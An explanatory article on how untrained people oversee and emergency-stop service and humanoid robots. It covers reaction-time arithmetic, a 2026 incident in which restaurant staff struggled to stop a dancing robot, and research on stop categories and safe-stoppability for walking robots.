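# Human oversight of home and workplace robots by non-expert users

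## Who oversees the robot, and what they have to do

Human oversight of a robot means that a person watches a machine that acts partly on its own, and corrects it, takes over from it or stops it when something goes wrong. In factories, this was mostly work for trained staff, and a fence that kept people away from the robot made much of it unnecessary. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) explains that if people cannot get near the robot, engineers only have to show that the separation holds, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. A robot that carries plates through a restaurant or fetches things for someone in bed cannot work behind a fence. Sensors and software provide some of the protection a fence would, and whoever is nearby has to do the rest. That person is often a non-expert user, someone who uses or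 works beside a robot without professional training in operating it.

### The people and the arrangements

*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) sets out a standard list of human roles in robotics research: a supervisor who monitors the whole system, an operator who triggers actions and checks them, a mechanic who changes the hardware, a peer who joins in the task, and a bystander who may be able to do a few things with the robot but probably does not know which. The list suits a team whose members know their roles. Roles are less clear in homes and restaurants, where it helps to sort people by how they came to be near the robot.

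The owner bought the robot and usually set it up. A co-worker, such as a waiter, shares a workplace with it. A patient or care home resident receives its help and may be the person least able to get out of its way. The employer seldom touches the robot but decides who gets training and how many people are on shift. A remote expert, usually an employee of the maker, sees through the robot's sensors and can control it from elsewhere. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) defines bystanders as people who don't share the robot's task or goal but still occupy part of its workspace. For oversight purposes, a bystander is someone who neither controls the robot nor agreed to watch it, such as a diner at the next table or a visiting grandchild.

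*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) points out that older adults are the intended beneficiaries of care robots but not always the main users of the controls. In private homes, relatives often do the setup and troubleshooting, and there can be long gaps between their visits. The person who knows how to stop the robot may therefore be elsewhere while it is moving around someone who doesn't know how to stop it.

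How much the overseer has to do depends on the arrangement:

- **Teleoperation** is direct control of the robot's movements from a distance, as when a clinician steers a video-call robot down a care home corridor.
- **Supervised autonomy** leaves the robot to act by itself while a person is expected to notice trouble and intervene. An owner who cooks dinner while a robot clears the table is in this position. So are the professionals in *Attune* (2026) who monitor sidewalk delivery robots over a remote link.
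- **Help on request** moves the noticing to the machine: a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the sofa and sends a message to its owner's phone.
- **Stop only** gives a person the power to halt the robot and nothing else, like a worker with a red button beside a robot arm. Even this can fail, as it did for restaurant staff in Cupertino who could not stop a dancing robot.

### Five steps against the clock

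An intervention is any human act that changes what the robot is doing, whether a correction, a takeover or a stop. To intervene, a person has to notice that something is wrong, judge that it calls for action, reach the control and use it. The robot then still has to get to a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone.

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) models how quickly a person can respond to a factory robot's dangerous movement. The person perceives the movement, decides whether to hit the emergency stop (the control that halts dangerous movement at once) and moves a hand to it. Perception typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. The model estimates reaching time with Fitts' law, in which the time increases with the distance to a target and decreases with the target's size. With the paper's constants, reaching a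 2.5 cm button 20 cm away takes roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

The person overseeing a robot has to tell dangerous movements from ordinary ones, which is hard because robots move all the time. They can miss a real danger or stop a robot that was doing nothing wrong. How much evidence of danger they need before stopping it depends on how each mistake would affect them. A worker under pressure to keep the production line moving will wait for stronger evidence. Someone who wrongly decides that there is no danger can get hurt even if they are able to react quickly.

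The model ends when the hand gets to the button. A robot does not stop at that instant, so the full condition for avoiding harm has one more term:

notice + judge + reach + act + robot reaches a safe state < time until harm

For a robot arm moving straight at somebody, the time until harm is distance divided by speed. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would reach a person standing still one metre away in two seconds.

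The two seconds include the time the robot takes to stop. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports that one arm takes 0.1 seconds to react to a stop command and another 0.43 seconds to come to rest, which leaves the person 1.47 seconds. In a pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, nine men who knew that the arm would sometimes overshoot, and who had practised with the button, stopped it in about 0.25 to 0.4 seconds. They also cite an earlier test in which people pressed a button to make a robot rise and it came towards them instead. Those people took 0.53 seconds on average, and a slow responder (two standard deviations above the average) would take 1.42 seconds.

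| Person and control | Notice, judge, reach, act | Robot stops | Total | Against 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarned, button close to hand | 0.40 s | 0.53 s | 0.93 s | 1.07 s to spare |
| Surprised and slow, button close to hand | 1.42 s | 0.53 s | 1.95 s | 0.05 s to spare |
| Forewarned, button three metres away | 0.40 s, plus a walk of 1.88 s | 0.53 s | 2.81 s | 0.81 s too late |

The sums are illustrative, since they combine different robots and different people, but they show where the time goes. When the button is close to hand, a surprised person spends most of the time noticing and judging. When it is three metres away, walking to it takes nearly all of the time, at the 1.6 m/s that *Safe physical HRI* uses as the default walking speed. If the person in danger is walking towards the arm at that speed, they close the one-metre gap in just under half a second. This arm needs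 longer than that to stop, so no overseer can stop it in time.

Safety bodies have used the same arithmetic to set speed limits. Japan's industrial safety association recommended that a robot move at no more than 14 cm/s while someone teaches it a task. At that speed, the arm travels just under 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, and the person teaching it might have their face 20 to 30 cm away. That leaves a gap of about 10 cm at most, and the calculation does not allow for the distance the robot travels while braking.

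What counts as a safe state also varies. The teleoperated robot in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) has two kinds of stop. One makes the motors hold the arms in position, and helpers can then move them by hand. The other cuts the power, and mechanical brakes lock the arm joints. Either will do for an arm in free air, but holding still is not safe if the arm has pinned someone's hand to a table.

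### When nobody has the job of watching

A trained operator at a fenced industrial robot seldom has to react quickly to prevent an injury. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual for its inspectors, recommends that workers get safety training before their employer assigns them to a robot and be able to show that they can do the job safely. While the robot runs automatically, safeguards should keep the operator away from every hazard, so a slow response may interrupt production but should not injure the operator.

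People do have to go inside the fence to program the robot, and the timing condition applies again there. But the robot then moves at 250 mm/s or less, which would extend the two seconds in the example to four, and the programmer typically carries a portable control unit called a teach pendant. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, found that moving a hand to the stop button on a pendant took only 0.11 to 0.17 seconds.

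None of the twelve men in that experiment had worked in robot programming or maintenance, but they knew that the robot malfunctioned often, had practised twenty stops, and had nothing to do except watch it. The waiter or the owner lacks that warning, practice and free attention. Non-experts probably differ from operators in these ways rather than in how fast they react.

The international standards body ISO has a safety standard for industrial robots, but it does not cover household consumer products or service robots within the public's reach (ISO, 2025). Service robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, and a revised edition was in final draft in June 2026.

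The most obvious problem is reduced attention. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) had nine people monitor a robot while doing another task. The robot travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding, and when the robot's movement began at the edge of their vision. These participants knew they were supposed to be watching the robot, which users at home or at work may not.

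Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, studied people who had no duty to oversee a robot. They left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, programmed it to make occasional mistakes, and filmed 49 customers and 43 errors. Customers eventually reacted to nearly every error, but their first visible reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became recognisable. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so some people reacted far later. Customers were using their phones in 38% of the interactions. Of the seven who came back for more coffee, three paid less attention over time, for example by walking away while the robot worked.

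Turnover adds to this. Care homes have rotating staff, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note, so someone who has learned where the stop button is may not be there a few days later. Private homes have no staff and very little technical help on site.

Giving someone the job of watching mainly helps with noticing problems; judging whether to stop the robot is still slow. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) describe workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while team members sat at the emergency stops. Once, the team replayed a recorded movement on the wrong robot. The woman at the emergency stop already had her hand over the button, but people in the room showed their unease in glances and worried noises for about ten seconds before she pressed it. By then the arm was close to a dancer's thigh, and she was afraid that she had not pressed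 the button properly. In another session, the arm bumped a dancer's back. The person at the button was visibly distressed but did not press it, unsure whether their own discomfort was reason enough to end the dance.

People hesitate over harmless mistakes as well. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to say "stop" if a robot did the wrong thing with a bottle or a can. When it went for the wrong object, they spoke up about five seconds after the action began, though the mistake was not visible at first. Many seemed to notice early that the robot was looking at the wrong object, but waited until the arm's movement confirmed the mistake. When told to stop, the robot put down whatever it was holding before it stopped moving. Putting the object down first is sensible with a ketchup bottle, but the delay would be dangerous if the arm itself were the hazard.

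Non-experts can also step in too soon. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels, with one chance per run to redirect it. Novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, often as soon as the robot stalled, and the robot then didn't cover significantly more area than it did when left alone. The novices gave no sign of knowing how little they had helped. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, and the experts rated theirs at 6.8, but this comparison is weak evidence because only seven novices and five experts answered that question.

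### Failed tasks, physical hazards and trust

The stalled tunnel robot and the wrong bottle are task failures, meaning that the robot does not do what someone asked, whether or not anyone is in danger. The arm near the dancer's thigh was a physical hazard. Comparing the 18.8 seconds from the coffee robot with the two seconds of the moving arm does not show that untrained people can never stop a robot in time. A missing coffee capsule is easy to overlook and harmless if spotted late, whereas an arm coming at someone's face may well get a faster response. Likewise, a waiter who catches every wrong drink has not shown that they can stop an arm. False alarms from novices who step in early waste some time with a tunnel robot, but stepping in early is mostly a good habit when a robot is near a person's body.

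A robot's errors can also create a risk of collision. Customers physically helped the coffee robot in 44% of its errors, for instance by handing it a cup, and such help can bring their hands into the space where the arm moves. Stiber and colleagues used a camera system that paused the arm whenever it detected a hand in that space, so protection from collisions did not depend on anyone watching.

Trust also needs to be separated from reliance. In everyday speech, trust is a feeling, which people can report to a researcher. Reliance is behavior, such as letting the robot carry on or following it rather than intervening. The customers who walked off while their coffee was brewing relied on the robot, whether or not they would have said they trusted it. The person at the button who watched the arm bump a dancer was uncomfortable but still let it run, partly out of faith in the dancer's skill.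 A questionnaire would have recorded the discomfort but not the reliance, which determines whether anyone presses the button.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this reliability, and it leads people not to intervene when they need to, as when they follow a robot they have already seen fail. Too little trust is also a problem, because Eder and colleagues observe that even a flawless robot may go unused if its makers cannot assure people beforehand that it is flawless.

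## Restaurant staff who could not stop a dancing robot

In March 2026 a video spread online of a humanoid robot dancing in a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California. The robot was too close to a table and kept hitting it. Three staff members grabbed it but struggled to stop it. Nobody was hurt. The incident is useful for studying oversight because the problem was obvious to everyone nearby, so the delay must have come from a step after noticing it.

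### One video and two accounts

The video lasts about two minutes. In KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the robot is described as waving its arms and kicking its legs while diners laugh and film. Then its hands slap a table and send chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggles to pull it away. Two more join in, and the robot keeps marching in place while they hold it, until it freezes mid-move. Ngo (2026) reports in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* that all three had to duck repeatedly to avoid its arms.

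Journalists who watched this footage disagree about what the first employee was doing with her free hand. TechSpot's *Watch restaurant robot malfunction scatter tableware* reports that she was using a phone, apparently to find the controls in the robot's companion app. Landymore, in *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout*, writes only that she was looking through her phone, "possibly to disable the robot". The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* (2026) describes the staff fumbling with a remote control. She was most likely using the phone app, but none of these reports quotes her.

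Haidilao told NBC News in a statement that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its movements were preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company said a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to a table than it normally would, and the lack of space affected its movement. It also said the robot was part of a pilot set-up, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts in Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026).

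An employee gave a slightly different account to the Mercury News, a local newspaper, saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" (quoted by Landymore). The employee said that the damage was a few spilled sauces and that the robot greets and entertains guests by remote control but does not serve food. Ngo, who also draws on the Mercury News, writes that the incident happened a few weeks before the video spread.

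The two accounts are compatible. The robot was beside the table because the guest had asked for it there, and the wrong button started a dance too big for the space. Haidilao's statement, as quoted in the press, doesn't mention the button, and both accounts come from the people responsible for the robot. Neither explains why the robot took so long to stop.

### The stop control on a comparable robot

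None of these reports names the robot's maker or model. The Daily Beast's story includes a photograph of a dancing humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, but it comes from a trade fair in Shanghai. AgiBot's X2 does a similar job, greeting guests and performing stored routines, so its user guide suggests what kind of stop control the staff might have had. The X2 is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg.

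AgiBot's guide describes two ways to trigger an emergency stop. On the remote, a PlayStation 5 controller, the user presses L1, R1 and Create at the same time. In the phone app, the user taps a button at the upper left and then confirms. Either way, the joints lose their force and the robot collapses.

Someone who has practised the three-button press can probably do it in a moment, but a waiter would not guess it. Two of the three buttons are also part of the command that makes the robot blow a kiss. The app is easier to work out but slower, because it requires an extra tap to confirm. This helps prevent an accidental stop, which would drop a 35 kg robot on the floor.

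Starting a stored performance from the X2's app also requires confirmation. If the employee in Cupertino launched the "crazy dance" through an app like that, the prompt did not prevent the mistake, and a similar one would have slowed anyone trying to stop the robot. None of the reports establishes which device started the dance.

AgiBot also requires X2 users to avoid cramped or crowded places, keep at least a metre clear around the robot while it performs, and train every operator in emergency response. It says nobody should intervene by hand until the robot has stopped and its power is off. One passage in the guide gives the clearance as 50 cm, but AgiBot's online version gives it as a metre. An X2's arm is about 44 cm long without the hand, so a robot dancing on the spot with a metre of free floor around it would not hit a table, regardless of who was controlling it from the phone.

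At the end of the video, the robot in Cupertino froze mid-move. That does not look like an X2's emergency stop, which makes the arms and legs go limp. The X2 has another mode that locks the joints in place, and staff may have used a similar one, or the dance may have ended in some other way. KTVU reports that staff eventually deactivated the robot, but not how.

### Where the response broke

The staff could easily notice the problem because the robot was throwing tableware around. They also seem to have understood quickly that they had to stop it once it hit the table, since Ngo describes employees rushing over. Someone who knew a rule like AgiBot's one-metre clearance could have stepped in earlier, when the robot was standing next to the table but not yet dancing.

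The response most likely failed at the third step, reaching the control. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the robot carried on for another minute with sauce on its hand. In the earlier example of a robot arm, walking three metres to a stop button took just under two seconds. Here an employee was apparently already holding the phone with the control on it, but she still could not get to it in time. Distance matters less when the button is somewhere in a phone app and the person looking for it is also wrestling with a robot.

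Alternatively, she may have pressed the right button and the robot may not have responded. In that case, the failure occurred after she acted but before the robot reached a safe state, and the video would look much the same. eWeek reports that Joanna Stern, NBC's technology analyst, said the robot had to have a kill switch and that the servers couldn't use it. That is a reasonable guess about how such robots work, but it is not testimony from the people who were there.

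Without a working stop control, the staff used their bodies to try to stop the robot, which put three people within reach of its arms. A rule like AgiBot's against intervening by hand should prevent this. But it is hard to blame the staff, because diners at a hot pot restaurant sit around pots of boiling broth, and letting the robot finish its dance beside one could have been much worse than getting hit by an arm.

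If the employee's account is right, the robot did the dance someone had told it to do. It created a physical hazard without failing at its task, so a system that only checked whether the task was complete would have recorded a success.

### Malfunction, operator error or design fault

Some coverage treats the incident as a malfunction. *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, does so partly because staff had to restrain the robot, which it takes as a sign of malfunction or of a failure to control the system. But staff would also have to restrain a working robot if they could not find the stop control. Better evidence would be a stop command that the robot ignored, or movements that were not part of the routine, and none of the reports establishes either. A software fault remains possible,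 since Haidilao has an obvious interest in denying one.

Operator error explains how the dance started, but not why it went on for so long. People often press the wrong button, and the mistake would hardly have mattered if someone could have cancelled the dance within a couple of seconds. The restaurant also seems to have seen the problem as operator error. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that the robot now dances more slowly, and Ngo reports that it stands near the entrance. Both changes make it less likely that anyone will need to stop the robot in a hurry, but neither helps a person who does.

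In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran blames the design. She argues that turning a robot off has to be obvious, immediate and practised, and that a robot should be designed not to perform when it is too close to something. Some performing robots lack good sensors for detecting what is nearby. The basic X2, for example, has neither the lidar (a laser distance sensor) nor the depth camera of the more elaborate X2 Ultra.

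A maker with a guide like AgiBot's could reply that it had warned against nearly everything that happened, from the crowded room to the people grabbing the robot. That would be a good answer for a factory robot, but it is less convincing for a robot that entertains guests, because they will always want it to come closer. AgiBot also promotes its software for creating robot performances as suitable for people with no professional background in programming or control, who are the least likely to have practised a three-button emergency stop.

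On the available evidence, an employee started the dance by mistake, and it continued because the staff had no stop control they could use under pressure. Neither the robot's model nor the staff's training has been confirmed. Legal liability aside, it is therefore unclear how much the maker and the restaurant were each responsible for the staff's inability to stop the robot.

### Other robots that escaped control in 2026

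Expertise might not have helped. In August, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing lay on the exhibition floor thrashing its arms and legs while its operators tried to shut it down. It had reportedly lost the connection to its remote control, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026). That report relies on a social media video and unnamed reports, and it does not identify the maker or say how long the robot thrashed.

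If the lost connection was the cause, the operators could have noticed the problem, decided to stop the robot, reached the control and pressed it without any effect. A remote stop works after a lost connection only if the robot is built to enter a safe state by itself when the signal disappears. The X2's stop has a similar weakness, because AgiBot warns that a remote with a low battery may fail to switch the robot between modes, and the emergency stop is one of those modes.

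In September, a robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article that cites Reuters. The robot finished with something like a bow or a martial arts pose. This suggests that it was running a stored routine while someone stood too close, much as in Cupertino, but the article does not establish the cause. The developer presumably knew how to use the control, but he lost it because he was within kicking range, which is a good reason to keep whoever holds the stop out of the robot's reach.

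Adevărul also describes a humanoid called Syoma, an attraction in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. Shortly after a customer pushed it, the robot walked towards him and made kicking movements until employees stepped in. The kicks may have been programmed, triggered by sensors that detected the push, or controlled remotely by a person. If a person was steering the robot, this was not a failure of autonomy, and it would be more useful to ask what that person could see.

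These videos don't help estimate how often such incidents happen. That would require knowing how many hours robots spend near the public and how often people try to stop them, including the times they succeed. Videos are bound to heavily overrepresent failures, because a two-minute struggle attracts millions of viewers, while a dance that a waiter stops after one second leaves nothing to film.

News coverage of the Cupertino incident rests largely on one video, one company statement and one newspaper's reporting, so the number of articles doesn't indicate how common such incidents are. The case does show that they are possible, since a restaurant put a humanoid robot among its diners without making sure that the staff on the floor could stop it promptly.

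### A hand already over the button

In the dance workshops that Benford and colleagues filmed, by contrast, each of the two robot arms had its own person at an emergency stop, with no other job during the dance. Other people ran the software and repositioned the robots, and the team had agreed beforehand when to use the emergency stops.

Their one emergency stop nevertheless had a cause close to what happened in Cupertino, because a recording was replayed on the wrong arm. The arms looked identical but stood in different surroundings, so a movement that was harmless in one place brought the second arm down towards a dancer. The dancer was leaning back on cushions with prostheses off, not performing. The team had added the cushions for safety, but they may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

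People in the room were uneasy for ten seconds, but most of that time passed before the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The operator then took about two seconds to stop it, compared with a minute or so in Cupertino.

The comparison is rough, because these were professionals who had discussed the risks in advance. The operator didn't have to search for a control, only decide whether to use it, and she later said she had worried about shutting down the robot while the dancer was having a great time. Afterwards the team discussed whether to give the button to a robotics expert, who knows what the robot might do, or a dance expert, who can tell a deliberate risk from an accident.

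A restaurant could copy part of this arrangement by giving one employee the remote, and no other job, for the few minutes the robot dances. That employee would need to practise the stop and know what it does. The arm in the workshop locked in place, so pressing the button too early would only have spoiled a dance. A humanoid that loses power can fall on whoever is next to it, which gives the employee another reason to hesitate.

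## What pressing stop does on a walking robot

On most machines, cutting the power is the safest thing a stop button can do. A factory arm has a fixed base, and its brakes lock the joints when the motors lose power, so it stays where it is. But a humanoid in mid-stride stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Without power it falls, and it may hit someone it would not otherwise have touched.

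EN 60204-1, the European standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its motors to slow down in a controlled way and loses power only once it is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

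A category 0 stop makes a walking robot fall. Category 1 lets it finish its step and stand, but it would then collapse when the power went off unless it had sat or lain down first. Category 2 keeps it on its feet while its motors and balancing software keep working. So no category leaves a standing humanoid in a state that stays safe by itself, as a locked arm does. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, because machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe.

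### The Siemens cell

In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how well existing safety engineering works for a humanoid. They built a work cell from parts that engineers already know how to certify, put a Unitree G1 humanoid in it, and looked at which safety problems remained.

The cell measures about 3 m by 1.5 m. The robot walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor blocks most of the access to the cell. A light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, covers the open side, and an emergency stop button supplements it.

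A stop begins when a person or the robot itself breaks a beam in the light curtain, or when someone presses the button. An input module passes the signal to a safety controller, an industrial computer built to catch its own faults, which determines that the robot must stop. The controller sends the command by radio to a program on the robot's own computer, and that program directs the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot stays still until someone clears the curtain or releases the button, and then confirms the restart on a panel.

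Siemens calls these stages detection, evaluation and reaction. In an ordinary machine, the reaction stage is a pair of contactors, heavy switches that cut the power. The humanoid cell has no contactors, so neither the curtain nor the button can make the robot collapse.

Safety engineers rate such a chain by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Ding and colleagues haven't calculated this for their own cell, but they quote figures from a Siemens reference design for a conventional emergency stop. These are 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ for detection, 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for evaluation and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the two contactors. The total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous running, which earns the design the highest grade in ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related controls. The method in a parallel standard gives a total of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸.

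In the humanoid cell, a radio link and the robot's walking software replace the contactors. Nobody has a failure rate for the walking software, so nobody can calculate a total failure rate for the stop function, however reliable the light curtain and the controller are.

### How long the robot takes to stop

The timing budget combines data-sheet values, settings and measurements:

| Step | Time |
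|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 ms (limit 192 ms) |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time at about 1.1 seconds, and the robot itself accounts for more than 90% of it. Their total assumes that the radio link takes 39 ms. The link can take up to 192 ms before a watchdog timer treats it as lost, which would bring the total to about 1.27 seconds.

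A light curtain has to be far enough from the hazard that the machine stops before a person can get there. The standard for calculating this distance assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a person covers about 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds and about 2 m in 1.27 seconds. Both distances are longer than the short side of the cell, even before adding an allowance for how far a hand can get through the beams undetected. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so Ding and colleagues restrict its speed and where it can go. They don't publish a final distance for the curtain.

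A person with a button takes longer to trigger a stop than a light curtain does. If a humanoid that takes 1.1 seconds to stop replaced the robot arm in the earlier two-second example, a surprised and slow responder would be about half a second late, even with the button close to hand. A forewarned person would still have about half a second to spare. These estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, but a long stopping time clearly leaves an untrained person little of the time needed to notice and judge the problem.

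The cell handles radio failures well. While the robot was moving, the team switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the network cable behind it and stopped the safety controller, three times each. The watchdog detected the lost signal every time, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. The robot that thrashed on the floor in Beijing lacked this behavior, if a lost connection was really the cause.

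Twelve trials are not many, though, and a robot that fell in one of every five such stops would still stay upright through all twelve about 7% of the time. The team also planned 20 to 30 trials each of people breaking the curtain or pressing the emergency stop while the robot walked, picked and placed. They have published a range of stopping times but no count of falls from those tests, and leave stopping distances at different speeds to a later study.

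### Why nobody can certify the robot's part yet

The effect of a stop depends on where the robot is in its stride. A humanoid can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stop. Stopping too abruptly can knock the robot off balance. Engineers therefore have to find the quickest stop that keeps the robot upright, a trade-off that Ding and colleagues say has no counterpart in the machine safety standards.

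The danger also continues after the robot has stopped, because a standing humanoid can fall if a sensor cuts out, a motor reaches its limit or the program crashes. An open contactor, by contrast, stays open without electricity or software.

Certifying all this would require knowing how often the balancing software fails and how many of its dangerous faults the system would detect. The software is the robot maker's own and runs on an ordinary computer not built to safety standards. Ding and colleagues put a standard industrial control program on that computer to receive the stop command. This clearly marks where the certifiable part ends, but the command still has to pass to the walking software, and no standard yet covers what happens after that.

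Even the stop category is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced halt to category 1, but a robot that keeps its power on to stay upright fits the definition of category 2 better. They note that the category depends on whether and when the power eventually goes off, which they haven't verified. The robot also has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but they leave it out of the safety argument, along with the rest of the robot, because its reliability is unknown.

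### Predicting whether a stop will work

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (March 2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens trained a neural network to predict which moments are worse than others for stopping the G1. Three of them also co-wrote the study of the cell.

They begin by fixing what a stop is. A separate program, the fallback controller, takes over and brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. For any state *x* of the robot, they then define

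V(x) = the probability that a stop starting from *x* reaches the standing pose within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint pushed past its limit on the way

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. If α is 0.95, for example, a stop from that state must succeed at least 95% of the time. V depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot, so better stopping software would make more states stoppable.

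The team estimated V in simulation, because measuring it on a real robot would mean letting the robot fall repeatedly. They recorded the robot's states as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and released it. They then put a simulated G1 into each of those states, started the fallback controller and noted whether the stop succeeded. They simulated only one stop per state, so each result was a yes or no. The network can still learn a probability from these results, because if nine out of ten nearly identical states end in a successful stop, predicting 0.9 for all ten gives the smallest training error.

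Labelling states this way takes a lot of simulation, and most states are easy to classify. The team therefore trained a first version of the network on evenly spaced samples from three runs of the task. They tested it against a fixed set of known answers to find the kinds of state where its errors were largest. In three new runs, they sampled those kinds of state densely and others only occasionally, then retrained the network and repeated the process. The extra samples are concentrated near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states, where the network is most often wrong.

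| Test and sampling method | Labelled states | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, targeted, 54 runs | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even, 30 runs | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, targeted, 33 runs | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, even, 33 runs | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

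The last column matters most for safety, because a missed unstoppable state means the monitor predicts that a stop will work when it won't. Targeted sampling did nearly as well as even sampling of the same 54 runs, with about 42% fewer labelled states. Its lead over the 30-run version overstates the benefit of targeting, because the network was also trained on more varied runs.

Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on five new runs recorded from the real robot. It recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states but raised a false alarm in 30% of the stoppable ones. The stops were again simulated, so these percentages don't measure how often a real G1 falls when someone presses the button.

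When Sun and colleagues sampled states evenly over time, about 28% of those in simulation and 35% of those from the real robot were unstoppable. This is their most worrying result, and they hardly discuss it. If the simulator is right, someone who pressed stop at a random moment in this task would cause a collision or a fall more than a quarter of the time. That is hard to reconcile with their description of such failures as rare.

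Typically, the robot failed because its upper body hit something during the stop while its legs stood still, not because it fell in mid-step. The fallback controller moves the arms to their set position without any information about what is around them. The monitor's warnings therefore came mostly during picking and placing, while ordinary walking looked fairly safe. Ding and colleagues worry mainly about the legs, but in this task the arms seem to have been the bigger problem, and a fallback controller that took account of the conveyor might remove much of that problem. Sun and colleagues propose using the failures they found to improve the controller, and adding a recovery movement that would bring the robot back to a stoppable state before it stops.

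### A prediction is weaker than a guarantee

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four levels on a common scale of safety reliability. They base this on a cautious setting at which the network recognised 99.4% of unstoppable states in simulation. At that setting it also flagged 38% of the stoppable states, so a robot that stopped at every warning would keep interrupting its work. (The setting was a low threshold, 0.47. By the definition of V a higher threshold should be more cautious, so the network's output in that test was presumably a score for danger.)

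The argument is not convincing because a certified failure rate, though also a probability, covers much more. The contactors' rating is based on how many switching cycles such parts last, what share of their failures are dangerous, and how many of those failures the system detects. The contactors also cut the power in the same way whatever the robot is doing. The 99.4% is the share of correct answers on test states from one task in one simulator. It doesn't cover a broken sensor or a crash of the program that runs the monitor, and it doesn't apply to a room that wasn't in the network's training data.

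When the team raised the floor friction in the simulator, the share of unstoppable states the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A robot tends to tip over the edges of its feet if they can't slip a little as it brakes, and the network had not learned to predict this. A factory can keep its floor the same, but a home may have tiles in the kitchen and a rug in the next room.

Ding and colleagues, writing five months later, are more cautious. They say that a monitor like this can reduce the remaining risk but does not provide a certifiable argument. That seems right, but the monitor is still useful because it could start a stop early, before the robot reaches a position from which stopping no longer works.

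### Wheels and lighter bodies

Ding and colleagues put driverless factory vehicles in the same group as fixed arms because both become safe when they lose power. A serving robot on a wide wheeled base also belongs in this group. It may need a brake on a slope, and an arm on top may sag or drop what it is holding, but the robot stays upright. A robot that balances on two wheels can fall over when it loses power, as a humanoid can.

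Making a walking robot lighter or softer reduces the harm from a fall but doesn't prevent the fall. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg robot like AgiBot's X2 drops half a metre as it collapses, the fall releases about 170 joules, as much as a 17 kg sack falling one metre. Halving the robot's weight would halve that energy. Springy joints and software that controls how the robot falls can soften the impact further. Ding and colleagues mention research on both, but that research is meant to limit damage and doesn't provide a certifiable stop.

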